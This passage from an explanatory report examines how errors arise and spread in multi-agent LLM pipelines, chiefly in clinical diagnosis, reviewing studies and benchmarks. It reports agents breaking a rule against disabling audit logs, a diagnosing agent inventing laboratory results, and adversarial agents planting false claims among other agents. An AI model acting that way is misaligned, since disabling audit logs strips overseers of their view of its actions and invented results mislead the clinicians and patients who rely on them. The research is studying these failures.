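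A rough calculation shows how much of the gap is left for poor fit. Start with the team in which Gemini gathers and GPT-4o does the other two steps, which scored 77.3%. Giving the gathering to GPT-4o lowers accuracy by 6.3 points. Replacing GPT-4o with Gemini as the diagnosing agent costs 1.5 points in the closest available comparison. If these effects simply add up, a team with both changes should score

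77.3 − 6.3 − 1.5 = 69.5%.

The best-of-breed team scored 67.7%, about 2 points less. Poor fit could explain this remaining difference, but so could chance or the different interpreting agent. Most of the gap comes from giving two jobs to models that were worse at them than their selection scores suggested.

The selection scores were therefore poor guides to how useful a model would be in the team. Across all 34 systems, Bedi and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.06) between the gathering score and diagnostic accuracy. They acknowledge that their measures did not capture whether the tests were relevant to the diagnosis, and they list using a single measure per step as a limitation. If they had ranked the gathering agents by plain coverage on the final set of patients, teams that used GPT-4o for gathering would have come last.

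The invented results are better evidence of poor fit, because an agent that can order its own tests has less reason to make up results. But the two teams in the failure analysis use different models at every step, so the explanation may instead be that Gemini invents results whenever it diagnoses without being able to order tests, whichever model gathered the information. Counting the invented results of the all-Gemini team, which scored 75.9%, would help to separate the two explanations.

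Information loss at handoffs is also a less convincing explanation here than in a chain of summaries. Each agent received the complete conversation, so the diagnosing agent could read every result the retriever had returned. It might still have misread an unfamiliar format, but the more basic problem was that some of the results it needed were never requested.

### Whether the wrong diagnoses were emergent errors

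The best-of-breed team made 385 wrong diagnoses. Gemini alone made 290, so it correctly diagnosed at least 95 patients whom the team misdiagnosed.

The 95 diagnoses may still not be emergent errors, because GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 might have given the same wrong diagnosis when working alone. To find out, the researchers would have to compare the three models' solo answers with the team's answer for each patient, not just the totals. The invented test results are stronger candidates, since Gemini working alone could have requested the real ones, but they would also need a case-by-case comparison.

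The study also does not show that each wrong diagnosis came from correct inputs. An information-gathering agent that stops without an essential test has failed at its own job, even if everything it passes on is true, and so has an agent that invents a laboratory value. Many of the system's errors therefore involve a fault in at least one stage, which a better test of that stage could have caught. The lower accuracy after assembly is still a failure of the system, and the researchers' component scores did not predict it.

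### Tests with newer models

All eight models date from 2024 or early 2025, and as of October 2026 nobody appears to have repeated the best-of-breed comparison with newer ones. Later studies have used the same patients or conditions for other purposes. *Thinking Like a Clinician* (2026) tests one agent system on the 2,400 cases. *MedGuideX* (2026) uses a version of the dataset that supplies all the information at the start, so it cannot test what happens when the gathering agent stops too soon.

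The Stanford diagnosing agent had to give an answer whatever information it had received. Two other designs would give such an agent a legitimate response to missing information. In *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent can request another test instead of making a diagnosis. In *Uncertainty-Guided Latent Diagnostic Trajectory Learning for Sequential Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), it has to state whether the evidence is sufficient.

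Outside medicine, a more recent experiment found a much larger effect. Hua, Karne and colleagues (2026), in *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report*, tested 81 combinations of models in a pipeline that answers questions requiring several facts. A planner decides how to approach the question, and a solver can search for information. Claude Opus 4.6 was the strongest model by itself but the worst planner, because it often answered from memory instead of letting the solver search. Accuracy was 31.7% with Opus in both roles and 74.3% when the small model Ministral 3 8B replaced it as planner.

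Only the planner differs between these two results, so the comparison is cleaner than the Stanford one. Hua and colleagues conclude that developers should evaluate combinations of models rather than each model separately. As in the Stanford study, though, the "best" component was judged by a measure that did not match its job. Opus was best at answering questions, but its job as planner was to delegate them.

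Formatting can also change the apparent value of a model. *MDIA* (2026) reports that replacing the reasoning model in a clinical pipeline lowered its score. The same replacement improved the next version, which also changed how the pipeline converted multi-turn conversations into a single text. Small samples could also mislead, since the version that ended 1.65 points behind had been 3.1 points ahead after 128 examples.

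Stronger models may avoid some of the failures the Stanford team found, such as stopping before any agent has ordered an essential test. *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* found that performance still depended heavily on the underlying model's ability, and that features such as fact-checking agents did not reliably make up for a weaker model. But a more capable model will not necessarily suit its role. Opus failed as a planner partly because it could answer so many questions by itself.

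## Planted falsehoods: how one false fact changes as agents pass it on

Bedi and colleagues had to trace wrong diagnoses back to their causes. Researchers can avoid this by planting a known false claim in a pipeline and following it from one agent to the next. These experiments show what happens to a false claim once it is in the pipeline, whatever its origin. Suppose a merging agent wrongly writes "No significant drug interactions" and another agent turns the plan into a discharge letter. The letter-writing agent receives the same sentence whether it came from a pharmacist, a copying mistake or a gap between three reports. Because these experiments measure propagated errors, they cannot show how often agents produce a false claim from correct outputs.

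### From a wrong number to an approved report

The financial pipeline that Singh and Pawar studied has four agents. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns the results into a report of 300 to 500 words, and a reviewer checks that the report is internally consistent. Only the researcher sees the filings.

In the paper's example, Boeing's cost of goods sold is $63.1 billion, but the researcher's output gives $71.2 billion, which is 13% too high. The analyst uses this figure to calculate that costs rose 8.3% in a year. The writer reports "significant cost headwinds" and invents a cause, supply chain disruptions. The reviewer approves the report because its figures agree with each other. A rise of 8.3% implies that the previous year's figure was about $65.7 billion, so the true figure would have shown a fall of about 4%.

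Singh and Pawar planted 346 false numbers in the researcher's answers to 140 questions about real filings. They changed amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. They then tried to detect the false numbers in each agent's output with GPT-4o, which was given no source documents, and with a simple program that compared numbers with the correct ones.

| Output checked | Detected by GPT-4o | Detected by the program | Detected by either |
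|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Detection fell most at the first handoff, where raw figures became calculations. A checker can look up $71.2 billion in a filing, but to check "costs rose 8.3%" it has to find both years' figures and repeat the calculation. The reviewer edited little, so detection stayed about the same at the last handoff.

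Some of the fall may have occurred because the writer left out planted numbers. In a later run of the same design with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no checks, only 60.7% of the planted numbers were still in the final report. Most of the others disappeared when the writer condensed the analysis, and no checker can detect a number that is no longer there. So the 23.7% that neither method detected in the final output may include many numbers that the writer had left out, although Singh and Pawar count them all as undetected survivors. But the survival rate seems to count only the number itself, so it could miss a report that drops the $71.2 billion and keeps the "cost headwinds".

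### Four states and three boundaries

Singh and Pawar describe the process as a Markov model, in which the chance of each step depends only on the false claim's current state. The claim can be a raw fact, a derived figure, part of a narrative, or invisible, meaning that the reviewer has approved it. A check, called a gate, can inspect the text at the boundary between one state and the next. The probability that the claim escapes, or passes a boundary undetected, is 1 minus the gate's detection rate.

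| Boundary | Gate's detection rate | Escape probability |
|---|---|---|
| Raw fact to derived figure | 75.4% | 24.6% |
| Derived figure to narrative | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| Narrative to invisible | 10.7% | 89.3% |

According to the model, the chance that a false claim passes every boundary is the product of the three escape probabilities,

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 10.6%.

In the experiment, 16.2% of the planted numbers reached the final report. Singh and Pawar attribute the difference to format changes, such as "$71.2 billion" becoming "71.2B", which can prevent a gate from recognising a number.

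Judging by their own counts, the multiplication also seems wrong. Together, the three gates caught 76.9% of the 346 false numbers, so 23.1% passed all three, more than twice what the model predicts. The first gate caught 261, and the other two caught only five more. If the gates had worked independently, the other two would have caught about 48 of the 85 that the first gate missed.

The 48.3% escape rate covers all the planted numbers, including the many that the first gate caught. The model should use the much higher rate for numbers that passed the first gate. About 94% of these also passed both later gates, probably because whatever hid a number from one gate, such as an unusual format, hid it from the next. More gates of the same kind would therefore help much less than the model implies. Fewer numbers reached the final report than passed the gates, presumably because the agents again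 left some out.

### What checks at handoffs achieved

Each gate was a program that compared the numbers in an agent's output with reference values. When a number was off by more than 2%, the gate attached an instruction for the next agent to use the correct one. Singh and Pawar compared this design with a pipeline with no checks and one with a single check after the last agent.

| | No checks | Check at the end | Checks at handoffs |
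|---|---|---|---|
| Planted numbers in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted numbers | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

They conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. The comparison doesn't fully support this, because the check at the end could detect errors but not correct them, so it could not lower the survival rate. In a fairer comparison, the final check would send the report back to the writer with the correct values. It would have had many errors to correct, since the comparison program recognised 67.1% of the planted numbers in the reviewer's output in the first experiment. Correcting a number before the analyst uses it is probably still better, because correcting it later also means finding every calculation and sentence based on it.

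The gates raised only one false alarm in 266 interventions, but in 87 cases the next agent removed the wrong number without inserting the right one. These gaps lowered the quality score. However, the grader judged internal consistency without seeing the filings, so a fluent report based on a false figure could outscore an accurate report with a number missing.

A hospital could use the patient's record as the reference. A gate that compared values and dates with that record could stop an eight-month-old kidney result from passing as the current one. It would miss the error in the case of the woman with atrial fibrillation and an arthritic knee, because apixaban agrees with her heart notes and naproxen agrees with her knee notes. It would catch that error only by comparing the two recommendations with each other. Singh and Pawar recommend a gate wherever parallel outputs merge, but they tested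 only a single chain of agents.

A gate with no reference to check against can only judge whether a claim is plausible. Singh and Pawar asked five models to find the false numbers in the researcher's output, and detection ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5. The models were better at spotting false percentages than false dollar amounts, since a company's costs can be 15% too high and still look reasonable. Newer models may do better, partly because they may remember the accounts of large companies, but that would not help them check a patient's potassium level.

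### Debates in which some agents have read a false passage

In a debate, agents answer the same question and read each other's arguments, so an agent with correct information has a chance to object. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) tests whether that chance protects a group when no agent intends to deceive but some have read something false. A language model wrote nine misleading passages for each of 1,142 questions on commonsense reasoning, factual knowledge and moral judgment. The agents were Llama 3.3, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120b.

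A false passage about the question lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, depending on the model and task. Irrelevant or empty passages usually lowered it by no more than 6 points, so the longer prompt was not the main cause of the drop.

For the debates, the researchers gave the same false passage to none, one, two or all of three agents. They compared each debate with a majority vote among three copies of the model that had read the same material but could not talk to each other. This baseline is needed because a vote offers some protection without any discussion. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time normally and 40% of the time after reading the false passage. If one of three agents has read it and they answer independently, the majority is right with probability

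0.8² + 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 76.8%.

That is nearly as good as one uninformed agent, because the other two can outvote the misled one. If two agents have read the passage, the figure falls to 54.4%.

With one misled agent, debate was never significantly better than the silent vote. On moral questions it was worse for all three models, by 7 to 12 points when the agents voted at the end. When two or all three agents had read the passage, debate improved the results of GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120b by up to 24 points over the silent vote, or up to 29 if the last speaker's answer counted as the group's consensus. Llama 3.3 gained in fewer cases and did worse than the silent vote on the commonsense questions.

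Even with these gains, a debate among three agents that had all read the false passage was 16 to 45 points less accurate than a single agent that had not read it.

Misled agents disagreed with the others far more often, which gave them more opportunities to change another agent's answer. But when an uninformed agent disagreed with a misled one, it was no more likely to adopt that agent's answer than that of another dissenting agent. The others adopted a misled agent's answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last, compared with at most 17% when it spoke first. A merging agent that reads reports in a fixed order might similarly give the last one too much weight, although the study did not test this.

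One of two remedies that Becker and colleagues also tried was a sentence in the prompt warning that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning raised accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and task, by up to 18 points under voting and 28 under consensus. When the passage was true or absent, voting accuracy changed by between −6 and +3 points, never significantly. These results are more encouraging than those from Sharma's tests of safety instructions on real records, and easier to interpret because each question had a known answer.

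The other remedy was a verifier agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote. It changed 2% to 25% of the final answers but never improved accuracy. The researchers suggest that the list came too late, after the agents had stated their solutions.

An ordinary false passage would probably do less damage than the passages in the debates did. Becker and colleagues used only passages that two model graders had confirmed as misleading. On the two tasks with yes-or-no style answers, these passages lowered a single agent's accuracy three to seven times as much as the unconfirmed ones did.

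### Why a later agent may trust clinical prose

A later agent in a clinical pipeline often receives text that reads like an ordinary hospital document, with no warning attached. Models seem poor at questioning such documents. In the Mount Sinai study, 20 models accepted fabrications from hospital notes in 46.1% of neutral prompts and from Reddit posts in 8.9%, according to HCPLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI*.

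In the study described in *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, two physicians inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real discharge notes. Physicians also selected 140 health myths from online forums and checked a set of invented vignettes. The researchers then asked the models to identify any incorrect or fabricated information. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* gives the example of a note with false advice to drink cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus. Several models accepted the advice.

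Eyal Klang, one of the senior authors, concludes that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. The gap between 46.1% and 8.9% is not enough to establish this, because the notes and the forum posts contained different falsehoods. The models' training data probably included many articles debunking popular health myths, but none about a recommendation that a physician invented for the study. The vignettes are also evidence against clinical style as a simple explanation, since the models seldom accepted the false claims in them. A single wrong line may be easier to miss in a long, otherwise accurate discharge note than in a short vignette.

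Another part of the study used the same claims and changed only how the prompt introduced them. Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that models accepted false claims more often when the prompt said an experienced senior clinician had confirmed them. When the prompt said many people supported the claim, acceptance fell by almost 20 points. This is better evidence that apparent authority affects a model's judgment.

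If so, an agent could make a false claim more credible just by rewriting it. Suppose a patient tells an intake agent she read online that she should stop her blood pressure tablets before a blood test. If the agent records this as "Patient to withhold antihypertensives before phlebotomy", a later agent sees what looks like a doctor's instruction. As with a lost qualifier, the rewrite drops the information that would have prompted doubt. The Mount Sinai experiment tested models reading documents rather than other agents' output, so how often this happens in a pipeline is still unknown. Its models were also explicitly instructed to look for errors, which an agent writing a summary normally would not be.

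Larger models accepted fewer false claims. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%. GPT-4o accepted 10.6%. Current models probably accept fewer, but a small, cheap model used for one stage of a pipeline may still accept false claims at the higher rates.

### Repeated claims and the search for one culprit

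Removing one message at a time to see whether the answer changes often fails to find the cause of a pipeline's false answer. Chidichimo (2026) shows why in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*.

The study measures how strongly a set of messages supports an answer. The support h is the log-odds of that answer over an alternative, as calculated from a model's output probabilities and limited to a fixed range. If M is the full set of messages, then for message i

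necessity = h(M) − h(M without i),

sufficiency = h(i alone) − h(no messages).

Suppose two agents each report that a patient is allergic to penicillin, and either report is enough to convince the prescribing agent. Support for the allergy claim is 3 with one or both reports and 0 with neither. Each report has a sufficiency of 3 − 0 = 3 but a necessity of 3 − 3 = 0, because removing it alone leaves support at 3. A search for a single necessary message would therefore miss both reports, even if the patient has no such allergy.

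Chidichimo's method, Collective Dependence Analysis, searches for the smallest group of messages whose removal takes away most of the support for a claim. One test used conversations in which agents scheduled meetings on shared message boards and adversarial agents falsely claimed that a participant was travelling all week. Chidichimo took 220 cases in which another agent had accepted the claim, removed some of the messages, and asked that agent again whether the participant was travelling.

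| Messages removed | False answers |
|---|---|
| None | 58% |
| The single most necessary message | 50% |
| A random set as large as the method's selection | 41% |
| The set selected by the method | 2% |

After the method removed messages, correct answers rose from 18% to 80%. It classified 188 of the 220 cases as redundant, meaning that any one of several messages could support the false answer alone. Even random removal worked better than removing the most necessary message, because random removal deleted about eight messages instead of one.

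The method removed an average of 8.2 out of 16.8 messages, about half the conversation. A simpler procedure, which ranked messages by their individual scores and removed the same number, starting with the highest, left only 4% of answers false. Removing enough of the copies seems to have mattered more here than finding the ideal combination, though the simpler procedure relied on Chidichimo's method to determine how many messages to remove.

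The claims came from agents that were trying to deceive, but redundancy also appeared without such agents. In a software-deployment task, agents wrote their own messages and sometimes broke a rule against disabling audit logs. Of the 485 violations, 61% were redundant. In those cases, agents still broke the rule 93% of the time after the most necessary message was removed.

Ordinary pipelines can create the same pattern by copying. If a false allergy in one old note reaches a summary, a drug list and a referral, the merging agent receives three documents that agree, and correcting one still leaves two with the error. The agent can avoid being misled only if its input shows that all three copies came from the same note.

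The problem in the hip-surgery patient's care plan is almost the reverse of redundancy. The plan listed two blood thinners, apixaban and enoxaparin, and was dangerous only because it recommended both. Chidichimo calls this pattern joint support. Removing either recommendation fixes the plan, so a search for necessary messages would flag both, although neither is wrong on its own. Chidichimo's method was less reliable on joint support. On tasks it had not been tuned on, it found exactly the right messages for 62% of joint pairs and none of four joint triples. GPT-6 Astra, given the full transcript, did far better on the artificial conversations, identifying the exact planted group in 2,516 of 2,520.

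A message can be necessary or sufficient whether it is true or false. When Chidichimo applied the method to correct votes in a social deduction game, the removals lowered the rate at which agents repeated those votes from 92% to 54%. A developer who wants to remove false claims still has to find out which claims are false.

### Benchmarks for finding the responsible agent

Several benchmarks test whether a model can read the log of a failed run and name the agent that caused the failure. Most also require the model to identify the exact step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that naming the agent is easier than identifying the step, because an agent may act many times in one run, so a model can pick the right agent but the wrong step.

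The benchmarks differ in where their errors come from. Who&When contains failures that human annotators traced afterwards. For Who&When Pro, researchers inserted one error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). Aegis-Bench contains 24,843 inserted errors in 9,533 runs, or about 2.6 per run (*Who Broke the System?*, 2026). A model has to name every faulty agent in the run.

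Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, report some of the latest scores on the first two.

| Benchmark | Failed runs | Errors | Best score, agent | Best score, exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 | traced afterwards | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro | 12,326 | one inserted per run | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| Aegis-Bench | 9,533 | often several per run | – | – |

The Who&When Pro scores come from 300 text-only runs, except for the agent score, which comes from the 89 of those runs that tested it. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) notes that the original Who&When paper reported step accuracies of only 25.5% and 8.8% on its two parts. Current models still do poorly on that benchmark if they simply read the whole log and answer. The three models that Deng and colleagues tested this way named the right agent about 62% of the time but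 the exact step only 15% to 18% of the time.

In the DeFA method, a model maps which steps used information from earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one run, a web-browsing agent retrieved tables of film rankings, and an assistant compared them to count the films in both top tens. The final answer was five instead of six because the assistant overlooked *Demon Slayer*, which the retrieved table correctly included. DeFA therefore attributed the error to the assistant's comparison rather than the search or the final answer.

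High scores on inserted errors may not reflect this kind of reasoning. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that a classifier reading one step at a time identified the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs from two of the agent systems in Who&When Pro. In one system, inserting the error had also removed the agent's reasoning from every later step, so the last step with any reasoning was the faulty one 99.7% of the time. GPT-4.1, which had no training on these clues, found the faulty step in 58.8% of that system's runs.

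Each failed run in Who&When Pro also has one known cause, because researchers inserted a single error that was enough to turn success into failure. Deng and colleagues define the decisive error similarly, as the earliest wrong step whose correction would make the run succeed. A false claim with several independent sources may have no such step, because correcting one source leaves the others. If the later copies all came from the first, correcting the first would work, but only if the developers reran the pipeline from that point instead of just editing that message in the log.

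The definition also fits the care plan with apixaban and naproxen poorly. The cardiology and knee agents made no mistake on the notes they had, so the merging agent made the first one. But the developers might do more good by telling the knee agent which drugs the others were considering, and a benchmark that only scores whether the right agent was blamed would give no credit for identifying that fix.

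## Whether several agents make more errors than one

Published comparisons disagree about whether several agents make more errors than one. Several agents were far more accurate than one under a heavy hospital workload, but far less accurate at a planning game. Much of the disagreement arises because the agents had different jobs. In some comparisons they divided up unrelated tasks, while in others they checked each other's answers or worked in a chain where each step depended on the one before.

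### Dividing unrelated tasks

The largest difference in favour of several agents comes from the workload study by Klang and colleagues. They gave four models batches of 5 to 80 short tasks of three kinds: finding research abstracts, copying fields from discharge notes and calculating drug doses. Either a single agent received the whole batch, or an orchestrator sent each task to a separate worker with one tool and then collected the answers. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference text exactly, apart from capitals and spacing.

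With five tasks, the orchestrated agents were right 90.6% of the time and the single agent 73.1%. With 80 tasks, accuracy fell to 65.3% for the orchestrated agents and 16.6% for the single agent. GPT-4.1-mini, the best of the four models, scored 96% in both designs with five tasks. With 80, it scored 91.4% in the orchestrated design and 33.9% as a single agent, and its single agent also used 65 times as many tokens, the word fragments that a model processes.

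In Mount Sinai's *Orchestrated Multi-Agent AI Systems Outperforms Single Agents in Health Care*, Klang says performance suffers when one system has to do too many different things at once. The experiment cannot separate the effect of variety from that of volume, because the batches mixed different kinds of task. It also lacks a baseline in which one agent does the tasks one at a time, each in a new conversation. The multi-agent system's workers did almost exactly that, so the benefit may have come from short prompts rather than cooperation. Some of the single agent's failures were technical, since the two weakest models returned no usable output for many large batches.

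The workers in this study didn't need each other's results, so there was little opportunity for an error like the care plan with two blood thinners. But the orchestrated agents' accuracy also fell, from 90.6% to 65.3%, even though each worker still had only one task. If the tasks in the larger batches were equally hard, the loss probably arose when the system handled the whole batch to assign the tasks, merge the answers or produce a valid final output. Someone who tested the workers on single tasks would have expected no decline.

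### Checking one answer

A second agent can also review the first agent's work. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Doctors rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much each would help or harm the patient. In each team of models, one wrote recommendations and one or two others revised them to avoid harm.

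The five best three-agent teams scored 8.0 percentage points higher on safety than the five best single models (95% interval 4.0 to 12.1). The score weights errors by severity, so this does not mean that 8% fewer patients would be harmed. Single models scored between 46.1% and 69.5%, so the gain is about a third of the gap between the worst and the best.

The comparison somewhat favours the teams, because Wu and colleagues picked the best five from about 145 teams but from only 31 single models. However, teams also had 5.9 times the odds of a safety score in the top quarter of all the systems tested. Three-agent teams did better when their models came from different companies than when they used one model three times.

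Review suits these cases because 76.6% of the severely harmful errors were omissions, and a reviewer can add a missing test. But the doctors rated each action separately, so the safety score may not reflect the danger of combining two drugs that are each suitable alone.

Whether review helps depends on how often the first agent is wrong. Let e be its error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and s the share of its correct answers that the reviewer spoils. The error rate after review is

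e(1 − c) + (1 − e)s.

Suppose the reviewer corrects half of the errors and spoils 5% of the correct answers. If the first agent is wrong in 20% of cases, review lowers the error rate to 14%. If the first agent is wrong in only 5%, the same reviewer raises it to about 7%. Even in the first case, 4 of the 14 percentage points are errors that the first agent did not make.

This may partly explain why, in the debates with planted falsehoods, discussion helped mainly when most of the agents had been misled. Discussion also helps only if the reviewer disagrees when it should. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that large models reached almost complete agreement and corrected few errors, while small models remained more independent. Wu and colleagues' better results with models from different companies are consistent with this.

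Some of the best results for cross-checking come from experiments that also changed something else. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a review of the field, reports that single agents hallucinated in 8% to 15% of outputs, and that cross-checking combined with document retrieval brought the rate close to zero. Retrieval can also reduce hallucinations in a single agent, and the experiments used synthetic or curated cases.

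### Adding weaker models

A strong model can also do worse when its answers are combined with those of weaker models. *Occam’s Razor in AI-assisted complex diagnosis* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, compared five single models with two kinds of team on 915 difficult cases. The best single model, GPT-OSS-20b, ranked the correct diagnosis first in 51.58% of cases. A team that weighted the models' contributions did so in 46.89%, about 43 fewer cases, and had a safety score of 4.99, compared with 5.50 for the single model. The researchers call this "ensemble degradation" and attribute it to noise from the mid-tier models.

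A simple majority vote shows how this can happen. Suppose a model that is right 80% of the time votes on yes-or-no questions with two weaker models, and all three make mistakes independently. If the weaker models are each right 75% of the time, the majority is right about 86% of the time. If they are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right only about 70% of the time, which is worse than the strong model alone. The vote is more accurate than the strong model only when the weaker models are each right more than two-thirds of the time.

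Weighting the strong model more heavily should reduce this problem, but the weights in the team that Cai and colleagues tested evidently did not prevent it. Their baseline was also demanding, because they compared the team with the model that turned out to be best on these cases, which a clinic would have to identify in advance. The Stanford best-of-breed team also lost to a single model, although its main problem was that an agent ordered too few tests.

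### Chaining dependent steps

In a chain of agents, the handoff from one to the next can help or harm the result. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain for patients with a suspected stroke. One agent summarises the case. The model under test then works through four steps based on treatment guidelines and decides whether to dissolve the clot with a drug, remove it mechanically, give standard medical treatment, or conclude that the patient has not had a stroke caused by a clot.

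On average across six models, 33.6% of cases had at least one hallucination with single models and 20.6% with the chain. At least one omission occurred in 38.5% and 24.5% of cases, respectively. But the single models answered in free text, without the guideline steps or the four options. A free-text answer leaves more room for invented details, and a developer could put both the steps and the options into a single model's prompt.

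Yan and colleagues also measured how much each part contributed to choosing the right treatment. The guideline steps added 6.3 percentage points of accuracy compared with a direct question, and the fixed options added 3.8. The summary, the clearest case of one agent preparing material for another, added only 0.6. In classifying the cause of the stroke, the summary added 4.1 points, while the fixed options lowered accuracy by 5.1. These figures measure accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence about what reduced the hallucinations.

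*Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis* separates the two changes better by testing both single models and teams with different prompts. Teams with guideline-based prompts were best at finding warning signs in headache cases. With the largest model, teams given simple questions beat a single model that had the guidelines, but with smaller models they did not always do so.

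A chain of agents may also be little more accurate than a single agent. *Inter-Agent Information Sharing in Multi-Agent Medical Diagnosis* (Shao, Shao and colleagues, 2026), another preprint without peer review, compared a single agent with four ways of passing information along a chain of diagnostic agents. The comparison used 297 cases and three models, and two doctors judged the diagnoses without knowing which system had produced them. The best chain was right 60.47% of the time and the single agent 59.36%, a difference of about ten out of 891 diagnoses. None of the four chains had a statistically supported advantage over the single agent.

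In one version, an agent recorded more conflicting evidence and more missing information than it did when the agents shared everything, but the final diagnoses did not detectably improve. A pipeline can therefore contain an agent that finds problems and still give the same answers. A small benefit from sharing information could have gone undetected in the study.

Because the benefit is so uncertain, the amount of computation also matters. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* cites a benchmark of clinical agents in which token use rose 10- to 100-fold, while accuracy rose by between 0.5% and 8.9%, a gain that was not statistically significant.

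### Gains on one task and losses on another

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure on six benchmarks, with roughly the same total number of tokens for single agents and teams. Teams did much better than single agents in some cases and much worse in others. Google Research presents this finding as a challenge to the common assumption that more agents are better.

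On a financial research benchmark, single agents succeeded 34.9% of the time, and teams with an orchestrator succeeded 63.1% of the time. This work is easy to divide, because one agent can examine a company's revenue while another looks at its costs.

On PlanCraft, a benchmark of crafting tasks in the game Minecraft, single agents succeeded 56.8% of the time and teams only 17.0% to 34.6%. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A team split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, although only the crafting needed its own agent. Each action also changes the materials available for the next, so the agents could not usefully work at the same time. Their messages used tokens that a single agent could spend on the task, so a team with a larger token budget might have done better.

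Teams tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, and this finding held up best in the researchers' statistical checks. Based on the review formula, one reason may be that a better agent leaves fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to spoil. The threshold is only a rough guide for hospitals, because their models and tasks differ from those tested. In a later test on web research, the best team raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 45% to 48% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 36% to 50%.

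### What "17.2 times" means

Kim and colleagues also claim that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centrally coordinated agents 4.4 times. Independent agents work separately, and a final step combines their outputs without checking them. The first figure cannot mean, as it seems to, that a team of such agents gives 17 times as many wrong answers as one agent. The single agents failed 53.4% of the time, so even a team that failed every time would fail only 1.87 times as often.

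The paper uses two different factors. The task-level factor compares how often the final result is a failure:

task-level factor = team's failure rate / single agent's failure rate.

The figures 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level factors, which estimate how errors spread through the agents' work before the final answer. Kim and colleagues derive them by analyzing the tokens in execution traces, the logs of what the agents wrote and did. An earlier version of the paper defined error amplification as the ratio of failure rates, which may explain why the figures are easy to misread.

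Applying the task-level formula to the paper's average success rates gives much less dramatic results.

| Team structure | Success rate | Task-level factor | Trace-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate as equals | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Orchestrator and workers | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Orchestrator, with some debate | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

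Independent agents failed 18% more often than a single agent (63.0 / 53.4 = 1.18). The other teams failed about as often as a single agent.

The paper's figures for factual errors also show that the trace-level factor is a poor guide to the final answer. Relative to a single agent's rate, the rate of factual errors was 4.6% higher for independent agents and, on average, 22.7% lower for teams whose agents checked each other's work. Those teams may have made more mistakes along the way and then removed many of them. In the paper's statistical model, the trace-level factor did not significantly predict success by itself.

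A separate argument puts a limit on the ratio of failure rates. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) considers n agents that each handle a different part of a job and make errors independently with probability p. If any error spoils the result, the ratio is

(1 − (1 − p)^n) / p,

which cannot exceed n. The independent teams that Kim and colleagues tested had three agents, so under these assumptions they could fail at most three times as often as one. The paper nevertheless cites the 17.2 in connection with its theorem, apparently treating a trace-level factor as a ratio of failure rates.

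### Fewer errors overall, but some new ones

Even a correctly calculated failure rate does not show whether a pipeline makes emergent errors. Suppose a hospital tests a single agent and two pipelines on the same 1,000 invented cases, and no case contains more than one error.

| Type of error | Single agent | Pipeline A | Pipeline B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooked test result | 90 | 40 | 110 |
| Wrong dose | 60 | 30 | 90 |
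| Wrong diagnosis | 50 | 20 | 60 |
| Two drugs that are dangerous together | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 120 | 260 |

Pipeline A lowers the error rate from 20% to 12% and is the most accurate of the three systems. But 30 of its 120 errors are care plans that contain a dangerous pair of drugs. If none of its agents recommends such a pair when working alone, a quarter of the pipeline's errors are emergent.

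Pipeline B is the least accurate system, with an error rate of 26%. Suppose it uses cheaper models than the single agent, and each of its false claims also appears when one of those models runs alone. Then none of its errors are emergent.

The hospital might reasonably choose Pipeline A, but it would need to know about the drug pairs. Its doctors may be used to looking for results that the single agent overlooked, but not to checking for drug interactions. The choice could also change if the 30 drug pairs would harm patients more than the 110 errors that Pipeline A avoids.

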